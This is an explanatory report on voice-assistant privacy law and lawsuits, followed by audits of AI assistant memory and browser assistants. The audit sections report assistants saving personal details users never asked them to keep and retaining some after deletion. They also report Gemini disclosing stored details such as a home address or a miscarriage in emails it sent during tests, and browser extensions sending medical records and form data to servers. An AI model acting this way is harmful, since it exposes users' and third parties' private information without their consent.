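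Accounts of what happened next differ. According to a 2019 news agency report in Business Recorder, before Hamburg had issued any order, Google promised to suspend review across the EU for three months. The annual report of the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI), *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (2020), states that the authority prohibited review for three months and that Google complied. The Irish regulator said that Google had already stopped in mid-July. If so, Hamburg extended a pause that had already begun.

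Hamburg also said that Google could lawfully resume review only if users actively opted in to the storage of their audio and Google warned them about false activations and recordings they might not notice. Google moved partway toward these conditions in September 2019, when it warned users about human reviewers, and closer in August 2020, when it switched to an opt-in for everyone. The regulator may have influenced both decisions, but Apple also moved to an opt-in in 2019, after bad publicity and without an order from Hamburg.

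The authority reported no fine against Google. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Yet by the end of 2019, according to HmbBfDI, European regulators had not penalised any large global provider for processing data across borders. Caspar blamed the system of lead regulators, in which other countries' regulators have nothing to decide on if the lead regulator never drafts a decision.

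His office opened a separate investigation into Facebook's transcription of voice messages (White and Drozdiak, *Germany Is Investigating Facebook for Transcribing Users' Audio Messages*, August 2019).

### Which uses of a recording need their own consent

After the Google case, Europe's regulators agreed to write joint guidelines on voice assistants. The European Data Protection Board published a draft in March 2021 and adopted the final version that July. Much of it applies purpose limitation, the GDPR rule that a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways that are incompatible with them.

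A voice assistant has to satisfy two laws. The e-Privacy Directive requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. The GDPR then requires a legal basis, such as consent or the need to carry out a contract with the user, for whatever the company does with the data. The table shows how the EDPB applied these tests.

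| Purpose | Does the company need separate consent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a request | No | The user asked for it |
| Training the software, including human review | Yes | The assistant already works without it |
| Recognising a person by voice | Yes, and it must be explicit | The voice becomes biometric data |
| Personalising content | Sometimes | It depends on whether personalisation is a necessary part of the service the user requested |
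| Profiling for advertising | Always | Users never explicitly request this as a service |

The second row matters most for the dispute over human review. The EDPB rejects the kind of argument Amazon could make, that its customers had agreed to training from the start because its 2018 paper listed it. The EDPB notes that companies routinely mention improvements in their contracts, but a customer usually signs up for an existing service, which can answer requests without using them for training. Even if a company needs recordings to build a better assistant, training is not necessary for its contract with the person who spoke.

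The guidelines also call for a separate opt-in for each purpose, so that a user can, for example, agree to voice recognition and refuse human review. Neither a single "yes" during setup nor a long privacy policy can cover both. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company makes users accept a 30-page policy that covers email, cloud storage and social media as well as the assistant. The EDPB considers the policy too complex to meet the GDPR's transparency standard.

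Assistants commonly keep recordings by default until the user asks for their deletion. In the EDPB's view, this breaks the rule that companies may keep data only as long as they need it. The EDPB names no company, but Amazon's default fitted the description. The guidelines call on companies to set a storage period for each purpose and to ask whether they still need the audio once they have a transcript.

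A company that discovers an accidental recording, for instance during human review, must check that it has a valid legal basis for each use of the recording, and delete it if it doesn't. Under the EDPB's approach, a recording's usefulness to engineers isn't enough to justify keeping it.

Companies also have to inform visitors and accidental users, no later than when they process these people's data. The EDPB concedes that this could be especially difficult in practice. It recommends signals that people can both see and hear, so that someone who isn't looking at a speaker can tell when it is sending audio.

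These guidelines explain existing law but do not require any company to change a setting. A national regulator or court still has to apply them to a particular product.

### The French investigation of Siri

France has opened a criminal investigation of Apple's handling of Siri recordings. It began with a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, sent to the Paris prosecutor on 13 February 2025, using the testimony of Thomas Le Bonniec, the former Siri reviewer. In *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*, a written question to the government, the member of parliament Philippe Latombe says the complaint was filed against persons unknown for invasion of privacy and unlawful processing of data, among other offences. French complainants often use this form, which leaves investigators to establish who was responsible.

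The cybercrime agency OFAC is leading the investigation, according to SC Media's *France opens probe into Apple's Siri data practices*. Le Bonniec wants investigators to find out how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it stores them. Apple denies misusing Siri data and has said it "has never used Siri data to create marketing profiles" or sold the data.

It is also unclear who listens to Apple users' recordings today. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple keeps certain voice samples for up to two years and that external contractors may review them, but Apple's published terms allow only its own employees to listen to audio. Investigators with access to Apple's records could find out which account is correct.

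The complaint also led to a class action in France, according to *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. Prosecutors began their criminal investigation six years after the events Le Bonniec described. Opening an investigation does not mean that they have found an offence, and neither they nor Apple appears to have announced an outcome.

### The federal case over children's recordings

The American cases relied on narrower laws on children's data, wiretapping, consumer deception and biometrics. In May 2023 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over recordings of children and its handling of deletion requests. They filed the complaint together with a settlement Amazon had already accepted. Four years earlier, advocacy groups had complained to the FTC about the children's version of the Echo Dot.

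The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets companies keep personal data from children under 13 only for as long as is reasonably necessary, and gives parents the right to have it deleted. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent intervened, and that it kept the transcripts even when parents deleted the recordings. It also alleged that Amazon told Alexa users they could delete their location data, then kept some of it. The government said Amazon benefited from keeping the children's recordings because they helped it teach Alexa to understand children's speech.

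Amazon denied breaking the law. Under the court order that settled the case, it had to:

- pay a civil penalty of $25 million, which went to the government rather than to families;
- delete the profiles of children who had not used Alexa for 18 months, unless a parent wanted to keep them;
- stop using voice and location data to create or improve its products after a customer had asked for the data's deletion;
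- tell users about the case and about its retention and deletion practices;
- set up a privacy programme for location data.

The order therefore forced deletion and changed a default, so Amazon now has to remove an inactive child's profile even if the parent does nothing. But the restriction on training protects only people who ask for deletion, which few owners in the 2019 survey had ever done. Amazon could still save every recording from adults who never opened the settings.

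The government never had to prove its allegations at trial, but the obligations are binding, and Amazon could face further penalties for breaking them.

### Apple's $95 million settlement

In August 2019, soon after The Guardian's report on Siri reviewers, Apple customers filed a class action in California. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations without anyone saying the wake phrase, and that Apple had shared recordings with contractors. Some also said they had seen advertisements for products they had only mentioned aloud.

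At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to settle for $95 million, about nine hours of its profit at the time, while denying wrongdoing. The settlement covered people in the United States who had owned a device with Siri at any time since September 2014. They could claim up to $20 each for as many as five devices if they swore that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation.

The settlement also required Apple to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, and to publish a page explaining how users opt in to having their audio reviewed. Apple had introduced that opt-in five years earlier, so the settlement did not change the default. No court decided whether Siri recordings had influenced advertisements, so the settlement left that claim unresolved.

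### Seven years of the Google Assistant case

The case against Google began in July 2019, and its settlement received final approval in October 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that devices with Google Assistant had recorded people who had neither said "Hey Google" nor pressed a button, and that Google had sent some of these recordings to contractors without consent. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that the plaintiffs amended their complaint four times and that it survived three rounds of attempts to dismiss it. Eight claims remained, including breach of contract and violations of the federal Wiretap Act.

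The plaintiffs wanted to represent people who had bought Google's devices, people whom the Assistant had recorded after a false activation, and people whose recordings had been sent to a human reviewer. In December 2023, Judge Beth Labson Freeman certified only the buyers, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. Certification lets named plaintiffs pursue a claim for a whole group, but does not mean that the claim is true. The judge found that the buyers had a suitable representative and the other two groups did not. She did not find that recording those groups had been lawful.

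This left the people at the centre of the 2019 reports without a certified class, while customers could sue over a purchase. The buyers claimed breach of contract and unfair competition, which concern what Google promised and sold rather than what its reviewers heard.

Much of the delay came from disputes over where and how to hear the case. In February 2023 Google asked the judge to send many of the claims to arbitration, a private alternative to court that customers had allegedly accepted when they bought or set up a device. She refused in January 2024 because Google had waited four years to ask. A year later, Google tried to stop more than 69,000 people from leaving the class action to pursue their own arbitration claims, and she denied that request too.

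In February 2025 Google asked for a ruling in its favour without a trial, arguing that the buyers could not prove most parts of their claims. The judge had set a trial for that September, but the two sides settled before it took place. They filed a redacted copy of the agreement, *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), on 23 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) reported preliminary approval in March, and Freeman gave final approval on 13 October. Google still denies wrongdoing.

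The settlement brought back a privacy class for people whose conversations the Assistant had recorded by mistake. About 1.49 million people filed claims. The lawyers receive one third of the money, or about $22.7 million, plus $1 million for costs:

$68 million − $22.7 million − $1 million = $44.3 million

$44.3 million ÷ 1.49 million = about $30 each

Administration costs and awards of $5,000 to each of the four named plaintiffs reduce the average payment slightly. Payments also differ widely between the two groups. Rijo reports that buyers can expect about $18 to $56 each, while members of the privacy class, such as a visitor whom a speaker recorded by accident, can expect about $2 to $10.

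Most eligible people did not file a claim. Law360 put the class at 30 million people in May 2025, before the settlement added the privacy class. The full $68 million divided among 30 million people would be about $2.27 each.

According to published accounts, the settlement pays for past recordings. Google had already stopped saving recordings by default and made human review opt-in, so the defaults a court might have ordered it to change were largely gone. The threat of liability may have encouraged those changes, since the plaintiffs sued in the same month as the VRT NWS report, but Google made them long before it knew what the case would cost.

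### The Alexa class action in Washington

*Garner v. Amazon*, the main case over accidental Alexa recordings, has gone further than the Apple and Google cases in that a judge has ruled on part of the substance. Alexa users brought the case in Seattle in 2021. According to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, the users alleged that Amazon recorded private conversations without consent and used the recordings for its own purposes.

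The court divided the plaintiffs into "registrants", who had registered an Alexa device, and "non-registrants", who lived with a device someone else had registered. The registrants argued that Amazon had misled customers about its recordings, in breach of Washington's Consumer Protection Act. The non-registrants relied on wiretapping laws.

In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik allowed the registrants, but not the non-registrants, to sue as a class. As MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) explains, damages under the state wiretapping laws depended on how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, and the plaintiffs had offered no method for counting them. Measurements of false activations can't supply that count, because they provide a rough rate for a speaker, not the number of times it recorded a particular child or flatmate.

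In March 2026 the registrants lost their class claim too. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington decided it without a trial, which a judge can do when no important facts are in dispute, in its *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Lasnik found that Amazon had disclosed the possibility of accidental recordings, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Some non-registrants can still pursue individual wiretapping claims, including under Florida and Maryland law, Courthouse News reports in *Amazon wins partial dismissal in Alexa wiretapping class action*.

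Amazon won on a limited question. The judge decided that it had not deceived its registered customers in the way they alleged. He did not have to decide whether those customers had read the disclosure or would have agreed to each use of an accidental recording.

The European Data Protection Board doubts that an accidental activation can count as valid consent. A warning that a speaker may record by mistake can therefore defeat a deception claim in a US court without making the recording lawful in the EU.

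The registrants asked Lasnik in April 2026 to reinstate their claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence. Amazon opposed the request in May, saying it had "clearly" and "repeatedly" disclosed its practices, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. If the ruling stands, only people who never registered an Alexa device will still have claims in the case, and each will have to pursue theirs alone.

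### The Illinois voiceprint class

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers data that can identify people by their bodies or voices. Before collecting such data, a company must tell people in writing that it will do so, explain why and for how long, and obtain a written release. The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so plaintiffs do not have to prove how much a violation harmed them.

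The case against Amazon concerns voiceprints, the models of individual voices that Alexa uses to recognise people. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon created them without the notice and consent that BIPA requires, which Amazon denies. On 6 November 2025 a federal judge certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since 27 June 2014, according to Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025), a podcast from a law firm, puts the class at 1.2 million people. (The case has two names: Levine calls it *Wilcosky v. Amazon*, and Duane Morris calls it *Gundersen v. Amazon*.)

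The potential damages are much larger than in the Apple and Google settlements. One negligent violation for each of 1.2 million people would cost Amazon:

1.2 million × $1,000 = $1.2 billion

That illustrates the risk to Amazon. It isn't a forecast, because no court has found a violation and settlements usually cost much less than the maximum. But unlike the non-registrants in Seattle, the Illinois plaintiffs don't need to count recordings. They need to show that Amazon created a voiceprint without proper consent.

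In March 2026, an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the certification. A first mediation in February had produced no settlement. The two sides scheduled a second for 29 October and had to report to the court by 5 November, but they do not appear to have announced a settlement since.

While the case was pending, Amazon changed its terms from automatic voice recognition to a voice ID that users set up themselves. An opt-in is closer to what BIPA requires, and it would also fit the EDPB's view that explicit consent is the only realistic basis for recognising people by voice. The lawsuit plausibly prompted the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

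### Delay, money and effect

The table compares what each action had achieved by late 2026. It counts the time from the earliest complaint, lawsuit or news report that led to the action.

| Action | Time taken | Money | Effect | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg and Google's human review | Weeks | None | Paused review and demanded an opt-in | Regulator's action |
| EDPB guidelines | Two years | None | Set out which uses need consent | Guidance |
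| US government and Amazon | Four years | $25 million | Forced deletion, and changed the default for inactive child profiles | Settlement with a binding order |
| Apple class action | More than five years | $95 million | Paid for the past and confirmed earlier deletion | Settlement |
| Google class action | Seven years and three months | $68 million | Paid for the past | Settlement |
| Alexa class action, Washington | Five years so far | None | None so far | Class claim rejected; some individual claims remain |
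| Alexa voiceprints, Illinois | More than seven years so far | None | None established | Class certified; no ruling on liability |
| French investigation of Siri | Nearly two years so far | None | None so far | Investigation |

The largest payments did not bring the largest changes to the products. Hamburg's regulator took no money from Google, but it stated its conditions while the company was still deciding how to restart human review. Apple and Google had already been using their new defaults for years when the American class actions settled. Amazon, which kept the least protective default for human review, has so far paid only the penalty in the children's case, which was not about human review.

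Money can still influence future products if companies expect the next lawsuit to cost more than the data is worth. The Illinois case is the most likely of these to have that effect because its potential cost rises with every person whose voice a company analyses without consent.

### The same laws and AI assistants

Plaintiffs have begun to use these laws against AI assistants, with mixed results so far. One proposed class action accused Google of using Gemini to track people's private communications in its email, chat and video call services. A federal judge in California dismissed it in 2026 without ruling that Gemini's access was lawful, and allowed the plaintiffs to revise their complaint. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, they had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced.

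It is harder to make specific allegations about an assistant that reads email than about a speaker. The plaintiffs in the speaker cases could point to leaked recordings, reviewers' accounts and, for Amazon and Google, a history of clips that owners could play back. Someone who suspects that an assistant has read their mailbox may have no record of which messages it opened. Without a log or a leak, they may not be able to describe the access in enough detail to get the evidence that would prove it.

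AI notetakers, which transcribe and summarise meetings, resemble smart speakers in shared homes because they record people other than the person who chose them. In *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, Ruehr, a privacy lawyer, describes a case alleging that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations, and a complaint alleging that a bot from Granola joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. Ruehr advises companies to treat these products as tools that capture communications and carry wiretapping risks.

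Plaintiffs have also sued over newer products under the Illinois law. A September 2026 lawsuit alleges that Zoom's AI Companion collected and shared meeting participants' voiceprints without the consent that BIPA requires (Richards, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a similar case about Meta's Messenger (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle*, 2026). That decision lets the case continue but does not establish that Meta collected any voiceprints.

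For agents that act in several services, purpose limitation may matter more than wiretapping law. Suppose an agent reads a customer's email to find a flight confirmation and add it to a calendar. Under the EDPB's reasoning about voice assistants, the company could treat this as necessary for the service the customer requested. It would need separate consent to train a model on the same email or use it for advertising. Connecting the mailbox would not count as consent to those uses, just as saying "Alexa" is not consent to human review.

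An agent's purpose can be very broad. "Answer this question" limits what a company needs to collect, but "help me manage my life" could justify access to almost anything. In *Tech Futures: Agentic AI* (2026), Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned that organisations might define purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks, and that agents might process more personal information than a task needs. The report sets out the regulator's early thinking and is not formal guidance.

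Other official advice is also cautious and mostly non-binding. In 2025 the EDPB published *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a report by an outside expert, Isabel Barberá, whose worked examples include a travel and scheduling assistant. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority covered design in more depth in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The authority advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain bound by existing law.

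## What audits find in assistants with memory and tools

Researchers have studied what AI assistants store and share by using invented users, donated chat histories and intercepted network traffic. They found that assistants store far more than users ask them to, and that deleting the information does not always remove it.

### How ChatGPT's memory grew

OpenAI has documented, with dates, how ChatGPT's memory has changed. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced the first test, and the company recorded later changes on the same page. *Dreaming* explains the 2026 redesign, and the help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how memory worked as of October 2026.

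| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Tests memory with a small share of users | Starting point |
| September 2024 | Offers memory to free and paying users, and starts telling them when it updates a memory | Wider, with a new notice |
| April 2025 | Draws on all past conversations for paying users, unless they had turned memory off | Wider |
| June 2025 | Draws on recent conversations for free users | Wider |
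| June 2026 | Begins replacing the list of saved memories with a summary that a background process writes | Wider |
| By October 2026 | Includes connected apps, such as Gmail, among the sources for memory | Wider, by choice |

From its launch, ChatGPT's memory feature could save details without being asked. OpenAI told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". If a parent mentioned that her toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later suggest a jellyfish for the child's birthday card. OpenAI also said at launch that it might train its models on memories unless the user turned this off, and it still applies that rule to personal accounts.

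OpenAI's memory change in April 2025 comes closest to permission creep. People who had accepted a list of saved facts now had an assistant that drew on every past conversation unless they found the setting to prevent it. But OpenAI kept the new feature off for anyone who had already turned memory off. A month earlier, Amazon had shown less respect for its users' earlier choice when it withdrew local processing from the Echo owners who had selected it.

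Since the 2026 redesign, memory has depended even less on users' requests. The background process combines details from many conversations and revises them over time, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. Users can read and correct the summary, though OpenAI warns that it may omit details. Selecting "Don't mention this again" leaves the underlying information in place. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file that contains it, then disconnect any app that holds it. Alexa owners, by comparison, could delete a day's recordings with one spoken command once they had enabled that feature.

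OpenAI has also begun showing ads to people on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. In a test, it matched the ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. Users have separate switches for personalised ads and for the use of past chats and memory. Those who turn personalisation off still see ads based on their current conversation.

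Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a narrower arrangement, in which OpenAI does not yet use memory and asks users before personalising their ads. Under the first arrangement, users may instead have to opt out. The two accounts may apply to different countries, since OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

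*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, but not in the assistant from the French company Mistral. Meta AI and Perplexity both had long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it while the researchers were preparing their audit.

### Who decides what ChatGPT saves

OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The longer help page also includes details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful.

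*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that users had asked for only 4% of the memories in its sample. Later audits, including the one by Jarin and colleagues, cite the other 96% as the share that users did not initiate.

The data came from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their right of access under the GDPR to get their data from OpenAI and then donated it. Of these, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in total. The researchers searched the message before each memory for terms such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found them in 84 cases:

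84 ÷ 2,050 = 4.1%

A keyword search can miss requests to save something, because people can ask ChatGPT to do so without using any of the search terms. It can also count messages that have nothing to do with memory, because one of the terms is "note that". The terms the paper lists are all English, although 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

A second study makes it unlikely that language explains the result. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found that 95.4% of 7,051 memories were saved without one.

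ChatGPT is working as designed when it saves a detail unasked, whereas a false activation is a malfunction. Some users will also have seen the notice that ChatGPT had updated a memory and been happy to keep the memory. But Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that the notice did not always appear, and neither study shows how many users read it.

In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the memories, or about 144, contained data from the GDPR's special categories, which include health and religion. Only 84 memories of any kind had followed a request, so even if all of those were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories unasked. This estimate is rough because an AI model labelled the memories, and its labels for personal data matched human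 annotators' labels only 74% of the time.

Most memories were accurate. The same model classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, and another 14% as following logically from it. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9%, though some may have come from uploaded files that it did not have access to. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and the assistant saved a memory that they liked Nirvana. About half of the memories described the user's state of mind, usually a preference or goal, but sometimes an emotion such as loneliness.

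### Health information in chats and memories

Zaman and Hoque also examined how much health information people give ChatGPT. In February 2026 they collected the chat histories of 1,057 people, which included 179,057 conversations. An AI model labelled 21.3% of the conversations as containing personal health information.

The most common disclosures in this broad category were an age, gender or occupation given as background to a health or fitness question, followed by diet, exercise and sleep habits. The model rated 3.6% of all conversations as high risk, for example because users named their hospital or revealed a stigmatised condition such as HIV.

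The researchers argue that memory increases the danger by turning passing complaints into lasting traits. In one example, altered to protect the user, ChatGPT stored that someone "experiences a persistent dry cough". The concern is reasonable, since the memory may outlast the cough by years. But their data do not show that memory concentrates the riskiest material. The high-risk share was almost identical in memories (3.63%) and conversations (3.62%), and symptoms made up a smaller share of health disclosures in memories (4%) than in conversations (16%).

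Their estimate of how many memories contain health information is also unreliable. The model labeled 41% of memories as containing health information, yet it gave 82% of all memories the lowest risk score, which was meant for memories without personal health data. At least 1,600 memories therefore received contradictory labels. If the risk scores are right, about 18% of memories contain health information.

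Both studies cover the older list of saved memories. By September 2026 OpenAI had made the new summary the default. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the data that users could download no longer included individual memories. If they are right, researchers can't repeat either study on the new system, because both relied on those downloads.

### Five assistants and two invented users

Jarin and colleagues invented two users so that they would not need donated data. Each user had 83 attributes, such as a home address, a medical condition and a favourite food. The researchers chose unusual details so that a correct answer would probably come from the account's memory, not a guess. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 automated sessions on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot.

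In the first part of the audit, the invented users mentioned details about themselves while asking for everyday help, but never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the memories, checked any memory page the assistant offered, and asked it about each attribute. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each check revealed. The total also includes answers to a general question about what the assistant remembered.

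| Assistant | On the memory page | In answers about each attribute | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 81% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | about 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 31% |

Claude retained the least of the five, but it still retained almost a third of the attributes without being asked. That does not fit Zaman and Hoque's description of its memory as relying mainly on material that users manage themselves.

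The paper's main finding on transparency is that the share of attributes users could see was about 20 percentage points lower than the share the assistants stored, averaged across the five assistants. The memory pages showed an average of about 17 of the 83 attributes, roughly half of the 35 or so that the assistants revealed when asked about each one. The gap varied widely. Claude's page showed as many attributes as its answers revealed, while Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none.

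In the second part, the invented users pasted in a document or email that contained their details and words such as "remember", then asked for help with the text. Copilot's total rose from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%, while Replika's fell. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers, after ordinary conversation, but stored half of them after the pasted text.

The closest equivalent in the audit to a false activation occurs when a user asks the assistant only to summarise an email, but it also stores the email in response to a trigger word that the user did not direct at it. A smart speaker makes the same mistake when it responds to an actor saying "Alexa" on television.

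### What survived deletion

Jarin and colleagues next deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and repeated their questions. All five assistants still disclosed some information. The next table shows how often direct questions about an attribute produced the correct information before and after the memories were deleted.

| Assistant | Ordinary conversation: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
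|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

After deletion, Claude and Gemini no longer disclosed most of what they had disclosed before. Deletion was much less effective for ChatGPT, which could still supply an invented user's medical history and drug use. Copilot's results are hard to interpret because deletion made almost no difference in one part of the audit and stopped nearly all disclosure in the other.

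The audit waited only 48 hours, so it shows that deletion did not take full effect in that time, but it cannot show whether the information was permanent. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. When a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the information it remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. Asking the same questions after five weeks would help show whether the information persists.

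Jarin and colleagues also do not describe a comparison account that had never received the details. An assistant could guess a person's gender or whether they drink alcohol without being told, though it is unlikely to guess an unusual address. A comparison account would show how often such guesses occur, which matters most for very low figures such as Claude's 0.6%.

### When stored details reach other people

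In the audit's final test, the researchers checked whether an assistant would pass stored details to someone else. They tested only Gemini, because no other assistant completed tasks such as sending an email on its own during the experiments. They counted a disclosure only if the detail appeared in the delivered email and had not come up in the current conversation.

Gemini disclosed the stored detail in 31.9% of tests, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address, the names of relatives and information about a miscarriage. It disclosed only about 10% of identifiers.

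The accounts contained details from pasted text with the word "remember" in it, all forms of memory were on, and the researchers designed the requests to bring the details out, so the rate of one third cannot be applied to ordinary emails from Gemini. The test, which they describe as a proof of concept, shows that a detail from an old conversation can reach an outsider through a tool even when the user has not mentioned it in the current one. An approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it, would prevent this only if the user read the email carefully.

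On the early Echo, an outside developer received only the content of a request. An assistant with both memory and email can send someone information from any earlier conversation, and the recipients can change with every task.

### Browser assistants and the pages they send

A browser assistant is an extension that adds a chatbot to a web browser and can read the pages the user opens. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten popular ones for Google's Chrome browser, including Sider, Monica, Merlin, Harpa and Perplexity. (The "Copilot" in their sample had about 30,000 installations and was apparently not Microsoft's assistant.)

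The researchers used each assistant on ten public websites, such as a news site, and ten private ones, such as a university health portal and an email account. On each site they asked for a summary of the page and then for a specific detail, while software on their laptop decrypted and recorded the traffic leaving the browser. Iqbal and colleagues had a less clear view of the Echo because they could not read its encrypted traffic.

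None of the assistants appeared to monitor pages continuously when the user was not using the assistant. But when a user asked for a summary, an assistant could send far more than the user had typed. Several assistants sent medical records from the health portal and students' grades from an educational site to their makers' servers. Harpa sent the full page contents on all 20 sites, although its entry in Chrome's extension store read "we do not collect or sell userdata". Merlin also sent what people had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax agency's refund page.

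The request is a little like a wake word because it marks the point at which data starts to leave the user's control. A speaker normally sends the sentence that follows the wake word, but a browser assistant can send an entire medical record even if the user wanted one line explained. Two of the assistants, Sider and Copilot, also started automatically whenever the user searched the web.

Some of the information went to other companies. Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps. Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics company.

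Two assistants had better safeguards. Perplexity sent the page's address to its own server, which fetched the page without the user's login. This protected private pages but also meant that Perplexity could not summarise them. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website. A third approach is to process the data on the user's own computer. Vekaria and colleagues cite Microsoft's Recall, which records the screen and lets the user work with the recordings through local AI. This limits who receives the data but not what the feature captures, which can include anything the user opens.

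### Whether profiles followed the user

Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They posed as a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked equestrian sports. They revealed these facts through searches, then asked the assistants about them, first in the same browser tab and then in a new one.

Four of the ten (Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot) carried all five facts into the new tab and used them to suggest holiday activities. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong sign of a profile. Harpa used the facts in the original tab but not in the new one.

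The evidence that assistants learned from browsing alone was weaker. Sider and Monica correctly answered that the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports after the researchers had only visited related pages. But they gave the same two answers in a control test before receiving any information, so these answers don't show that the assistants had profiled the user.

The new tab was part of the same browsing session, so the experiment did not test whether a profile would last until the next day or appear on another device. The researchers did find that Harpa and Copilot stored the user's chat history in the browser and sent all of it with each new question. The stored history could remain after the browser closed.

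### One snapshot at a time

Like the smart speaker researchers, Jarin et al. and Vekaria et al. worked from the outside with information they controlled. This approach limited which products they could test. Jarin et al. left out Grok, for example, because its defences against automated use made testing unreliable.

Mistakes are harder to define for assistants' memory than for smart speakers. Researchers can use subtitles to check whether anyone said a wake word, but they have no equivalent way to check whether an assistant should have saved a detail, because that depends on what the user wanted. The person who mentioned a toddler may welcome the jellyfish card, while someone else would prefer the assistant to forget the child. Studies of invented users can't measure such preferences, and the studies of donated chats did not ask donors which memories they wanted.

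These audits also cannot show that permissions widened, because each describes the products at a single point in time. Dash and colleagues got nearly the same figure for unrequested memories as Zaman and Hoque, but the two studies drew on different people and used different search methods, so the similarity does not prove that ChatGPT's behaviour stayed constant. The evidence of widening comes from OpenAI's announcements.

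An assistant can change even during a single audit. OpenAI began introducing its redesigned memory to paying US users in June 2026 and planned to extend it to free accounts over the following weeks. Jarin and colleagues tested free accounts in June and July, so their ChatGPT results may come from two memory systems.

Repeating the same test would reveal such changes, as it did with the Echo Dots. Jarin and colleagues plan to share their software and data, which would let other researchers give the same 83 attributes to new accounts each year. If an assistant stored more of these attributes by default than the year before, that would be direct evidence that its memory had widened, even if the company had not announced a change.

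## How people grant permissions to agents

Memory is on by default in most AI assistants, so many users never decide whether to allow it, but many agents show an approval prompt before they change a file or send a message. Few smart speaker owners changed their privacy settings, while someone who works with an agent may have to answer dozens of prompts a day. Companies can count the answers, and people approve almost all of these prompts.

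### Claude Code and its prompts

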